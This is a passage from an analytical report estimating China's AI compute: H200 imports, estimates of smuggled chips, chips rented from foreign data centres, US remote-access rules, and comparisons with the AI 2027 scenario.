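| In storage in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 1.5 points |
| Grunewald's forecast | 730,000 | 1.8 points |
| US limit under the January rule | just under 1 million | 2.5 points |
| IFP's estimate of demand without US limits | more than 2 million | more than 5 points |

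The H200s on the mainland also add little to the compute China already had. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at roughly 2.8 million H100e, so 100,000 more would increase it by less than 4 percent.

Whether the Hong Kong chips count depends on the definition. A count by location would include them if it treats Hong Kong as part of China, as US export rules do. A count based on Nvidia's sales would include any that Nvidia had recorded as sold. Neither count would measure how much compute Chinese developers could use, because chips in a warehouse can't be used to train models. But if Beijing approved the imports, China's usable compute could rise by 600,000 H100e within months without any further H200 shipments from Nvidia.

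Grunewald's forecast for legal H200s was about seven to fifteen times too high. His forecast for Huawei's Ascend chips was too low, since Epoch AI now expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100e in 2026, nearly three times his figure. The two errors roughly cancel out. Chinese-designed chips and H200s together will probably add 0.9 to 1.6 million H100e in 2026, not counting smuggled chips, compared with his central estimate of 1.2 million from all sources.

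The errors may be related. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues, like other supporters of exports, that China builds its own chips faster when it can't buy American ones. If every H200 replaced an Ascend of similar performance, exports would bring Nvidia revenue and keep Chinese developers dependent on its software without changing China's share of compute. IFP argues that American chips would instead add to the Chinese total, because Chinese chipmakers can already sell every chip they make.

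For 2026, the evidence supports IFP's position. Memory supply limited Huawei's production, and Huawei raised its prices sharply, so customers would probably have bought all of its chips even if more H200s had been available. The argument for exports is stronger over several years, since guaranteed demand could encourage more investment in Chinese factories. But Beijing can guarantee that demand whatever Washington does, as it did by restricting H200 imports.

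*AI 2027* assumed that the United States would keep its export controls and enforce them poorly. It didn't predict that Washington would permit sales of a chip as strong as the H200. Those sales could have pushed China's share above the scenario's 12 percent, but so far they haven't. In the scenario, legal imports add 250,000 H100e between mid-2025 and mid-2026. But Beijing's ban kept out most H20s from September 2025, and most H200s seem to have arrived after the period ended. Weaker Nvidia cards might have brought legal imports close to that figure, but probably not far above it.

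The policy change would have mattered at that scale only if China had imported far more chips. If American designers produce 26.1 million H100e in 2026 and Chinese designers produce about 1.1 million, 12 percent of the total is 3.3 million. Without smuggling, China would have to import about 2.2 million H200s, more than twice the US limit, just to get 12 percent of the year's new compute.

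## Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e of AI chips into China by the end of 2025. That is three times the compute of all the H20s Nvidia legally sold there before the April 2025 ban. The true number could be less than half or more than twice this estimate.

The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Ascends from proxy fabrication count as Chinese-designed chips.

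### Evidence for a hidden trade

Analysts can estimate chip smuggling in two ways, both based on evidence that can be misleading. They can start from known cases and add an allowance for undetected ones, or compare two sets of records that should agree and treat the difference as possible smuggling.

Prosecutions usually give the firmest numbers, because investigators can obtain invoices and messages. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company. They explicitly place only $510 million of these servers in China, although they also allege that most of the front company's orders went there. Courts haven't yet ruled on many of these allegations. Charges can also come long after the shipments, so a count for a recent year is nearly always too low.

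Press investigations cover more cases, but with weaker proof. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to late 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia found about 86,000 of them in an audit, but not the other 50,000. The missing chips weren't necessarily smuggled. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. However, two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

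Resale listings are easy to find because Chinese law doesn't forbid selling chips that are under US export controls. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* nearly 100. Several sellers may be advertising the same stock, though, and some may be exaggerating. A company that arranges its own imports wouldn't appear in the listings.

Chinese procurement records are reliable but show very little of the smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found records of universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026.

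Chipmakers' sales by country would list Megaspeed's purchases, worth at least $4.6 billion, under Singapore even if some of the chips went to China. Large sales to a small country can be a sign of smuggling, and Singapore has arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). But many legitimate companies also buy through Singapore.

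Customs records depend on what shippers declare. In October 2026 Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million of servers that were declared as electric components but suspected of containing controlled AI chips, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

### Epoch AI's two estimates

Epoch AI estimates both how many smuggled chips leave the legitimate supply chain and how many reach buyers in China. The two estimates should be about the same, because every smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

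For the first step, which it calls diversion, Epoch AI lists the alleged cases from 2024 and 2025:

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| All | 157,000 | 282,000 |

Two cases account for nine tenths of the compute, and the evidence for one of them is disputed. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and anywhere from none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It also discounts all the allegations by about 20 percent, in case the reporting is wrong. The last adjustment is for smuggling that nobody has detected:

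smuggled compute = alleged compute × part that really reached China ÷ part of smuggling that comes to light

Using the middle of the range for both large cases reduces the alleged compute from 282,000 H100e to about 190,000, and the general discount reduces it further to about 150,000. Epoch AI's central assumption is that a quarter of smuggling becomes known, so the total is about 610,000. Its full model, which repeatedly draws random values for all the inputs, has a median of 530,000.

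Epoch AI estimates the second step, resale, by multiplying the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. It assumes 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each usually selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It allows for much larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the US government had stopped H20 sales and the *Financial Times* reported more than $1 billion of smuggling. In the middle of the 2024 ranges, about 75 vendors sell 1,600 chips each, for a total of 120,000. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which brings the total number of smuggled chips to about 146,000.

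| Estimate through 2025 | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined estimate is an average that gives more weight to the diversion estimate, whose cases come with specific quantities. Its interval is narrower than that of either estimate alone. This would be fully justified if the errors in the two estimates were unrelated, but they are probably related, because five cases appear on both lists and both estimates depend heavily on reporting by a few news organisations.

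The median estimate of smuggled compute is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and roughly a third of China's. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had made or legally imported 1.1 to 1.2 million H100 equivalents by then, so smuggled chips would be about a fifth of China's compute at the low end of the estimate's interval and well over half at the high end.

### The assumption that matters most

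Epoch AI's biggest uncertainty is the detection rate, the part of smuggling that journalists or investigators eventually find. The simple calculation above shows how much depends on it:

| Detection rate | Smuggled compute through 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Varying this number alone reproduces almost the whole interval of the diversion estimate. The main text of *Diversion and resale* gives its range as 10 to 80 percent, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent. The discrepancy affects only the low end of the diversion estimate.

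No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI uses the rates for other crimes. Authorities detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. Epoch AI thinks these are better comparisons than drug smuggling, where police have to intercept the goods. Once investigators catch a company diverting servers, they can also find earlier shipments in its records. This is a sensible argument for a higher rate than for drug seizures, but it doesn't establish whether the rate is 15 percent or 50 percent.

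The disputed Megaspeed case also has a large effect on the total, because the model multiplies it. Removing it from the simple calculation lowers the total from 610,000 H100e to about 440,000.

New allegations could push the estimate up. Grunewald cites a report in The Information that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. The report is based on two people who know her. The 240,000 chips are more than the total in Epoch AI's list, though some may already be counted in its Megaspeed entry. Adding them to the list and dividing by a quarter again would be a mistake, because the model already allows for a large amount of undetected smuggling, which could include these chips.

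### The Malaysian trade gap

Customs data can be used to check smuggling estimates without relying on a detection rate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, who also wrote *Diversion and resale*, published this comparison in September 2026 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*.

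Smuggling would explain the direction of the gap well. An exporter breaking US rules has a reason to hide the shipment when it leaves Malaysia, which has required permits for American AI chips since 2025. The Chinese importer usually has much less reason to hide it.

But the two countries may be using different rules to record trade. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) explain in *No Red Flags* that China records where goods were made, while the exporting side records where it ships them. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a distributor in Singapore, who sells it on to China, China counts an import from Malaysia and Malaysia counts an export to Singapore. These sales involve smuggling only if the server contains controlled chips.

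The same rule could hide smuggling. A server made in Taiwan and diverted through Malaysia should appear in China's figures as Taiwanese, so the Malaysian gap would not include it. This matters because much of the hardware in Malaysia comes from Taiwan. In March 2025, Taiwan sent Malaysia $1.9 billion of computer systems, up from $3.4 million two years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*.

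These statistics also include ordinary servers, which China can legally import. Freight costs and shipping delays cause smaller mismatches, but they couldn't plausibly make one country's figure six times the other's.

If the entire $3.2 billion gap were AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, roughly $18,000 per H100e, it would represent about 180,000 H100e. That is a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all routes. The trade data are therefore consistent with the estimate, but they would also be consistent with a total half or twice as large.

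### The 1.5-gigawatt claim

SemiAnalysis published a larger figure in November 2026. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, excluding chips like the H20 that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The figure comes from the firm's commercial database of chip production and destinations. The article does not give a starting date or show the calculation.

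Converting gigawatts to H100e requires assuming which chips were smuggled and whether the power figure covers only the chips or the whole data centre, which draws about twice as much. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the B200, a Blackwell chip, at 1,000, but the B200 does about 2.25 times as many 8-bit operations per second.

| Chips in the 1.5 gigawatts | H100e, if the power is for whole data centres | H100e, if it is for chips alone |
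|---|---|---|
| All H100s | 1.1 million | 2.1 million |
| Half H100s, half B200s | 1.4 million | 2.9 million |
| All B200s | 1.7 million | 3.4 million |

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts the power figure to up to 1.5 million chips, which assumes one kilowatt per chip. That would be right for B200s if the figure covered only the chips. But analysts more often quote gigawatts for whole data centres, so 1.4 million H100e is a reasonable central estimate.

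That is about twice Epoch AI's median but still inside its interval. Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, which probably explains part of the difference. If smuggling had continued at the 2025 rate until mid-November 2026, Epoch AI's median would have reached nearly 1.1 million H100e. The two estimates conflict seriously only if SemiAnalysis counted just the power used by the chips themselves.

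In December, Nanos and colleagues published some of the evidence behind the claim. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. As they acknowledge, different recording rules produce mismatches and many of the servers are ordinary, so the ratio is much less informative than it looks.

Nanos and colleagues have stronger evidence from prices. Servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade with China cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and the average rose sharply in 2026. Ordinary servers cost far less, so many of these must contain AI chips. They find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026, but don't make clear how much of it went directly to China. If all $11 billion were spent on $400,000 servers with eight B200s each, it would buy about 500,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's estimate for the whole of 2025.

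SemiAnalysis also finds that factories ship far more chips than it can locate in data centres outside China. Some of the missing chips could be in warehouses or unreported data centres. A small error in the world total would also change the 1.4 million H100e figure a lot, because that figure is only a few percent of the total.

### Nvidia's response

Nvidia has changed its position on whether smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of it. In October 2026, before SemiAnalysis published its figure, the company called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

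On 1 December Huang told a congressional committee under oath that some Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China. He said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed hadn't diverted any, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026). His testimony did little to establish how many chips had been smuggled. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) reports that in nearly 12 hours he mostly answered that he didn't know or didn't recall.

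Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up 3 percent of the world's compute and a third of China's. Calling them "a drop in the bucket" could be fair relative to Nvidia's worldwide sales but misleading about their importance to China.

### Earlier estimates

In 2023, IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China* concluded that limited smuggling was happening and might grow. The first widely used estimate of its size, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), was around 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median estimate, smuggled chips supplied about 10 percent of the training compute China acquired that year and 6 percent of the inference compute.

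ChinaTalk extended this work to 2025. The table uses the medians from Epoch AI's comparison:

| Year | Earlier estimate | Chips | H100e | Epoch AI, chips | Epoch AI, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch AI's totals are higher partly because it assumes the smuggled chips were newer. It thinks that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which the *Financial Times* had described as the most sought-after model on the Chinese market.

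The agreement between estimates of the number of smuggled chips is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took its assumptions about vendors from the same CNAS work. Only the diversion estimate is largely independent.

### Compared with AI 2027

*AI 2027* assumes that smugglers bring 60,000 GB300s into China between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and counts them as 450,000 H100e. Measured in 8-bit operations, they would be worth only about 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 480,000, about 60 percent higher, although its interval of 190,000 to 1.3 million includes both figures. SemiAnalysis's figures for 2026 also suggest that the scenario's assumption was too low.

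The AI Futures Project expected smuggling to hold steady through 2027, but Epoch AI estimates that it tripled between 2024 and 2025. Smuggling may now be slowing, since Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. If the halt lasts and smugglers don't find other suppliers, the scenario's assumption, which was too low for 2025, could be too high for 2027.

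## Chips rented from foreign data centres

A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips can often rent them. The chips stay in a data centre in Malaysia, Japan or the United States, and the company's engineers use them over the internet. US rules generally allowed this until November 2026. The most plausible estimates for 2026 put the rented total at 0.7 to 1 million H100e. That is at least as much compute as Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

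Rented chips count towards China's usage share but not its ownership share, because the cloud company still owns them. Anthropic and OpenAI also rent almost all of their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI.

### A trade without public records

Chip sales appear in the vendor's accounts and often in customs data, but rental contracts and bills don't have to be public. King (2026) reports in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers and apparently don't tell the US government either.

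US officials don't seem to have their own estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security was still mapping how these companies rent Nvidia chips in August 2026. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had drawn attention to the practice. *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the Bureau gave no estimate when it announced its rule on remote access three months later.

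Tenants can also be hard to identify. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres to check customers for both direct and indirect Chinese ownership.

### Who owns the chips

Chinese companies rent from American cloud companies, rent from Asian operators, or own chips abroad themselves. Dean's ownership figures for *AI 2027* would put the chips in a different category in each case:

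| Arrangement | Counts towards China's ownership share | Counts towards its usage share | Category in Dean's ownership figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting from a US cloud company, anywhere | no | yes | United States |
| Renting from an Asian operator | no | yes | rest of the world |
| Owning chips in a foreign data centre | yes | yes | China, if the owner is one of the Big Four |

The largest known tenant is ByteDance, which SemiAnalysis describes as the biggest customer of Oracle, an American cloud company. By one estimate, the two companies' largest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, could have reached the equivalent of 250,000 B300 chips by the summer of 2026. That is roughly equivalent to 600,000 H100 chips in 8-bit operations.

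In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or about 34,000 H100e, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity under contracts of five to seven years.

There is less evidence about chips that Chinese companies own abroad. TweakTown's *Loophole*, which relays a report in The Information, describes Chinese companies both buying and renting Nvidia chips for use in the United States. Nanos and colleagues noted in December 2026 that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. In other countries, the Bureau has held since May that Chinese-owned subsidiaries need a licence to buy advanced chips. Chinese companies therefore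 probably rent most of the foreign compute they use.

Renting also gives Chinese customers access to better chips than they can buy. King points out that Blackwell chips are barred from sale to them and H200 licences are reportedly capped at 75,000 chips per customer, but rentals of either chip had no such cap.

### From 670,000 to 9 million

King's analysis, published in May 2026, gives a range so wide that its two ends need separate explanations. The upper bound starts with all the AI chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon sold from 2022 through 2025, and removes those that Chinese companies couldn't be renting:

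| Step | H100e left |
|---|---|
| All chips sold | 20 million |
| Without sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services | 16 million |
| Without chips set aside for the leading US developers | 11 million |
| After sorting through Nvidia's smaller customers | 9 million |

For the third step, King includes data centres that opened as late as May 2026, because new chips can take three to six months to test and put into service.

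The 9 million figure covers all the compute that cloud companies have available for commercial rent, so China could be using that much only if no other customer rented any. King considers this upper limit far out of line with what journalists have reported.

The lower bound of 670,000 comes from press reports of Chinese companies renting American chips. King thinks the true figure is probably close to this if the reports are accurate. It could be higher, because reporters will have missed some deals, or lower, because some of the capacity they describe may not have been delivered yet. ByteDance's cluster with Oracle could account for most of the total, so a delay at that site could lower the figure considerably.

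King also cites a simulation by ChinaTalk analysts that puts rented compute at about 1 million H100e, and calculates that this would increase China's compute by at least 80 percent. That implies China had no more than 1.25 million H100e without renting, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of what China had made or legally imported by the end of 2025. King therefore seems to have left out smuggled chips. If Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is included, 1 million rented H100e would increase China's compute by about 55 percent.

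Rented compute can also be estimated from how much compute Chinese companies use. ChinaTalk estimated that training and serving China's models takes about 2.8 million H100e. Subtracting the roughly 1.8 million located in China, based on Epoch AI's figures, leaves 1 million, the same as in the simulation. This method is weak because ChinaTalk's analyst admits to a good deal of guessing about demand, and because the remainder ranges from almost nothing to about 1.4 million across Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips.

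### The forecast of 2.8 million

In October 2026 the *South China Morning Post* reported a forecast that China's remote capacity would grow from about 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of the story, attributes the forecast to IFP, the think tank that opposed the H200 and B30A sales.

IFP added up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud capacity:

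| | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1 million H100e | 2.8 million H100e |
| All other sources | 3.6 million | 6 million |
| Total | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |
| Rented part of the total | 22% | 32% |

About 65 percent of the 2027 total, or 5.7 million H100e, would be American-designed chips. Rented chips would make up half of those.

In IFP's forecast, China's rented compute grows 2.8-fold and the rest of its compute grows 1.7-fold. The world's 8-bit compute has recently been growing about 2.6-fold a year, so the forecast for rented compute is roughly what one would get by assuming that Chinese tenants keep a constant share of a fast-growing cloud market. A memory shortage limits Chinese chip factories and investigations hinder smuggling, but Chinese tenants can rent more chips whenever a new data centre accepts them.

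IFP used the forecast to argue for tighter limits on remote access, so it had a reason to prefer a high number, but its 2026 figure agrees with ChinaTalk's. Its 2027 figure is much less certain because it predates the November rule.

### Half of the rest of the world

Dean credited China with half of the compute owned outside the United States and China. At the end of 2024, that compute was 9 percent of the total of 8.5 million H100e, so China's half was about 380,000 H100e. This figure includes both rented and smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2024 is about 160,000 H100e, which would leave about 220,000 for rentals.

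That is plausible for the region Dean had in mind, given that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported 136,000 chips. If all the computer systems Taiwan shipped to Malaysia in March 2025 were AI servers priced like those in the Supermicro case, they would have contained about 100,000 H100e. But neither figure measures how many chips served Chinese tenants.

Nvidia's policy provides a rough check on the fraction. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the company was requiring its overseas cloud partners to do at least 51 percent of their business with non-Chinese customers. The quota would be pointless unless some partners rented more than half of their capacity to Chinese companies. Dean's figure of half may have been too low for those partners, but it was probably too high for the category as a whole, which also includes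 European, Japanese and Gulf companies with mostly local customers.

The shortcut does worse at later dates. The table applies it to Dean's projections, assuming that the rest of the world's share falls steadily from 9 percent to 5, and compares the result with later estimates:

| Date | Half of the rest of the world (H100e) | Later estimates, rented and smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 380,000 | 160,000 smuggled that year, rentals unknown |
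| End of 2025 | 690,000 | 1.3 to 1.7 million, using rentals from early 2026 |
| End of 2027 | 2.5 million | about 4 million, before any smuggling in 2027 |

The last figure combines IFP's 2.8 million with the 1.1 to 1.4 million smuggled H100e implied by the estimates for late 2026.

Dean's shortcut increasingly underestimates the compute China rents because it leaves out American companies' chips. ByteDance's largest known supplier is American, so the chips ByteDance rents from it are part of the 82 percent that Dean assigns to the United States. As American companies' share grows, his method counts fewer chips as available for China to rent, although Chinese companies can rent from American ones too.

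Dean's stated figure of 13 percent for 2027 is more plausible than the method behind it. The figure is 5 percentage points, or 5 million H100e, higher than what the Big Four own. Rented and smuggled chips together could have come close to making up that difference if rentals had continued to grow as IFP expected.

### Whether borrowed compute should count

A company keeps the models it trains on rented chips after the rental ends. If the United States had ended every rental in December 2026, Alibaba and ByteDance would still have had the models they had trained in Southeast Asia and what their researchers had learned from training them. Analysts count the chips that OpenAI rents from Microsoft and Oracle as part of OpenAI's compute. Counting those but leaving out China's rentals would make the American lead look larger than it is.

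Washington can put pressure on the foreign data centres that rent chips to China. By IFP's figures, losing access to those chips would have cut China's compute by about a fifth in 2026 and would cut it by almost a third by the end of 2027. A government would want to cut off access during a crisis over Taiwan or AI, which is also when China would most need the chips.

How fast the access disappears depends on who owns the data centre. The US government can give orders to Oracle directly, wherever Oracle's data centre is. It has less power over a Malaysian company that already has its chips. It can block further sales to the company, but this works only while the company wants more American chips. The Malaysian government could also step in, either to end the access or to preserve it.

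A scenario should count rented chips towards the research and training that China does before a break with the United States, but not towards what it can run afterwards. *AI 2027* mostly avoids this problem because its 3 million H100e for mid-2026 are all in China. Its story also centres on a national project that steals an American model, which a government is unlikely to run in an American company's data centre. Dean's usage shares of 13 and 14 percent could overstate what China would have after a break, because they include rentals that could end within months.

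### After the November rule

The US government began to use this power in November 2026, when it imposed the licence requirement for data centres that provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Tencent's deal in Japan is about 45 times that size.

The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips among them. It also covers chips that an operator bought for another purpose and later transfers to Chinese customers. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers the Bureau's claims about the legality of some earlier deployments contestable.

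According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, on 23 November. Companies and banks reacted before the 90 days were up. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Dell and Supermicro had told customers in the region that they couldn't ship servers already on order, that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks had paused loans for related projects.

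The rule still has two large gaps. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show people on shopping sites and social media. Recommending videos is a large part of ByteDance's business, and the same chips can train language models, so the exemption will be hard to police. The rule also covers only overseas data centres, so Chinese companies can still use chips in the United States.

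Most of the estimated 1 million H100e was therefore probably still in use in early December 2026. IFP's estimate of 2.8 million for the end of 2027 now looks too high, unless the Bureau grants licences generously or Chinese tenants move to American data centres.

Rhodium Group models a version of the second possibility, in which the Trump administration channels Chinese demand through the large American cloud companies. The United States would then have 7 times as much compute as Chinese companies in 2027 and 3 to 5 times as much by 2030, depending on how many chips China makes. If Washington instead enforced the limits on remote access, stopped smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences, the American lead would rise from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. Rhodium thinks the most likely course lies between the two, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will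 keep the administration from committing to either.

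## Independent estimates of the total, set against the scenarios

At the end of 2025, the chips inside China probably made up 9 or 10 percent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 7 to 14 percent. The 12 percent in *AI 2027* is inside that range but near the top. Estimates from outside the scenarios run from 5 to 15 percent, mostly because they count different things:

| Basis of the estimate | What it counts | Date | China's share |
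|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers | large clusters, by location | early 2025 | 15% |
| Chipmakers' sales | recorded sales to Chinese companies | end of 2025 | just over 5% of H100e, about 11% of power |
| Customs records | chips, by the country where they end up | 2022 to mid-2026 | about 10% |
| ChinaTalk's tally | chips in China and chips rented abroad | about the end of 2025 | 14% |

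### Counting supercomputers

The 15 percent comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which analyses Epoch AI's dataset of more than 500 large clusters of AI chips. The United States had about three quarters of the clusters' total performance and China had 15 percent. The dataset assigns each cluster to the country where it is located, so a cluster in Malaysia with Chinese tenants counts as Malaysian.

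The 500 clusters in the dataset had only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. A sample that small gives the right share for China only if researchers are equally likely to find Chinese and foreign clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese data as a lower bound, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. They are a lower bound on China's amount of compute, but the dataset could still overstate China's share, because it also misses most clusters elsewhere.

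For example, suppose China had 10 percent of the world's compute. If the researchers found 24 percent of China's compute but only 15 percent of everyone else's, they would estimate China's share at 15 percent. That could easily happen if Chinese local governments publicise their new computing centres while American companies keep quiet about theirs.

The AI Futures Project cited this dataset in support of its own estimate of 15 percent. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) still used the figure in November 2025, comparing it with Chinese government data. The figure was out of date by then, because the world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025.

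### Counting sales and shipments

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips by starting with chipmakers' sales and dividing the chips among owners using company disclosures, press reports and public analyst research. This method covers far more of the world's compute than a list of clusters because it includes chips whose location is unknown.

By this method, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Epoch AI notes that each of the top American cloud companies owned more than all the Chinese companies combined, and Google alone owned about a quarter of the total. The combined share of the five largest American owners rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

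The 5 percent figure was slightly too low, even counting only recorded sales. Nine days after publishing it, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from a catch-all category. The error inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, and correcting it raises China's share by about a quarter of a percentage point.

Epoch AI's customs-based estimate came out in October 2026. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, explains that it relies on the fact that companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. China ended up with about 10 percent of the compute but 18 percent of the chips. The average chip in China was therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere:

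(10 ÷ 90) ÷ (18 ÷ 82) ≈ 0.5

Customs records can also include some smuggled chips, which may explain much of the difference between 10 percent and 5 percent. The customs figure is the better comparison for *AI 2027*, which counts chips in China.

### Why power gives a share twice as large

Epoch AI's ownership data also give China about 11 percent of the world's AI compute when compute is measured in gigawatts, as *Europe 2031* noted. Epoch AI measures power by each chip's thermal design power, roughly the most it can draw for long periods. It multiplies the chips' power by 2.5 to estimate the power needs of whole data centres, which gives about 30 gigawatts for all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. The multiplier does not affect China's share because it is the same for every country.

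China's share is larger in gigawatts because of the chips its companies own, above all the H20. The H20 has less than a sixth of an H100's processing performance but draws more than half as much power:

| Chip | Rated power | H100e | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 400 watts | 0.15 | 2,700 |
| H100 | 700 watts | 1 | 700 |
| B200 | 1,000 watts | 2.25 | 440 |

ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's estimate that China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s. With the same multiplier, those chips would need 1.5 gigawatts. That is more than 40 percent of the 3.5 gigawatts *Europe 2031* gives China at the start of 2026, yet the H20s supply only about a fifth of China's recorded compute. Without the H20s, China would have about 7 percent of the world's power and 4.4 percent of its H100e, so they account for more than half of the gap between the two shares. Most of the rest of the gap comes from Huawei's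 chips and from the large number of efficient Blackwell chips that American companies own.

For inference, where H100e understates the H20, China's position may be somewhere between the two figures.

### ChinaTalk's 2.8 million

In spring 2026 ChinaTalk published two estimates of the compute available to China, and both came to about 2.8 million H100e. One adds up the chips from each source:

| Source | H100e | 90% range |
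|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| All | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is 14 percent of a world stock of 20 million. Without the rented chips it falls to 1.8 million, or 9 percent.

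ChinaTalk's estimate is only partly independent of Epoch AI, because it uses Epoch AI's data for Nvidia's legal sales, Huawei's production and the world total. ChinaTalk added its own estimates for smuggled and rented chips and a count for nine smaller Chinese designers, whose chips Epoch AI's ownership data leave out. Those nine had sold about 200,000 H100e in total. The largest, Alibaba's T-Head, had sold an estimated 470,000 chips, equivalent to only about 70,000 H100e.

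The range for the total is wider than it should be because ChinaTalk seems to have added up the four low figures and then the four high ones. China would reach 4.8 million only if all four sources were near the top of their ranges. If the errors are unrelated, the 90 percent range is roughly 2.2 to 4 million, or 11 to 20 percent of the world's compute.

The other estimate starts from demand. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other services need 237,000 H100e running around the clock. It then makes three adjustments:

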